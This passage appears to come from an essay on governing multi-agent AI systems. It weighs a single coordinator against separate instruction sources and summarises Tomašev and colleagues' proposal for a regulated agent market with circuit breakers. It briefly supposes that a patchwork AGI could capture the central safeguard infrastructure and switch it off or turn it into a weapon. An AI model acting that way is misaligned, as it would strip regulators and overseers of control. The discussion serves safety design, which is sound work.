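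The case against a coordinator is that it can spread one bad purpose to every part of a system. Suppose a company runs twenty robots, and any set of instructions has a 1% chance of being dangerously wrong. If each robot gets its instructions from a separate source, the chance that at least one robot is dangerous is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, but it is almost impossible for all twenty to be dangerous at once. If one coordinator instructs them all, the chance that any robot is dangerous is only 1%, but if one is, all twenty are. The average number of dangerous robots is 0.2 in both cases. Separate instructions are better if the company can survive small failures and learn from them, while a coordinator is better if even one dangerous robot would be a disaster. The figures for separate sources assume that their errors are independent, which is not true if all twenty use the same model.

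Tomašev and colleagues prefer a market with some central safeguards. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment, taxes would discourage them from harming others, and automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt activity when it became dangerous. They argue that such a system may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because regulators could act on visible transactions and would not have to align a hidden thought process. Their evidence is reasoning and an analogy with financial regulation. They acknowledge that many of the measures don't exist yet, and that agents could act too fast for people to verify each important decision.

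The safeguards would need some central infrastructure, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture it. Whoever captured it could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. They recommend several independent overseers with authority to investigate and intervene, but leave open how to keep those overseers accountable.

A designer could also reduce the damage by limiting the coordinator's powers. For example, the controller of a robot fleet might be able to stop the robots but not steer them. An attacker who took it over could then delay every parcel, but could not send twenty robots into the market. The same limit would prevent an uncompromised controller from rerouting the fleet in an emergency, and stopping isn't always safe, for example when a robot is halfway across a railway line.
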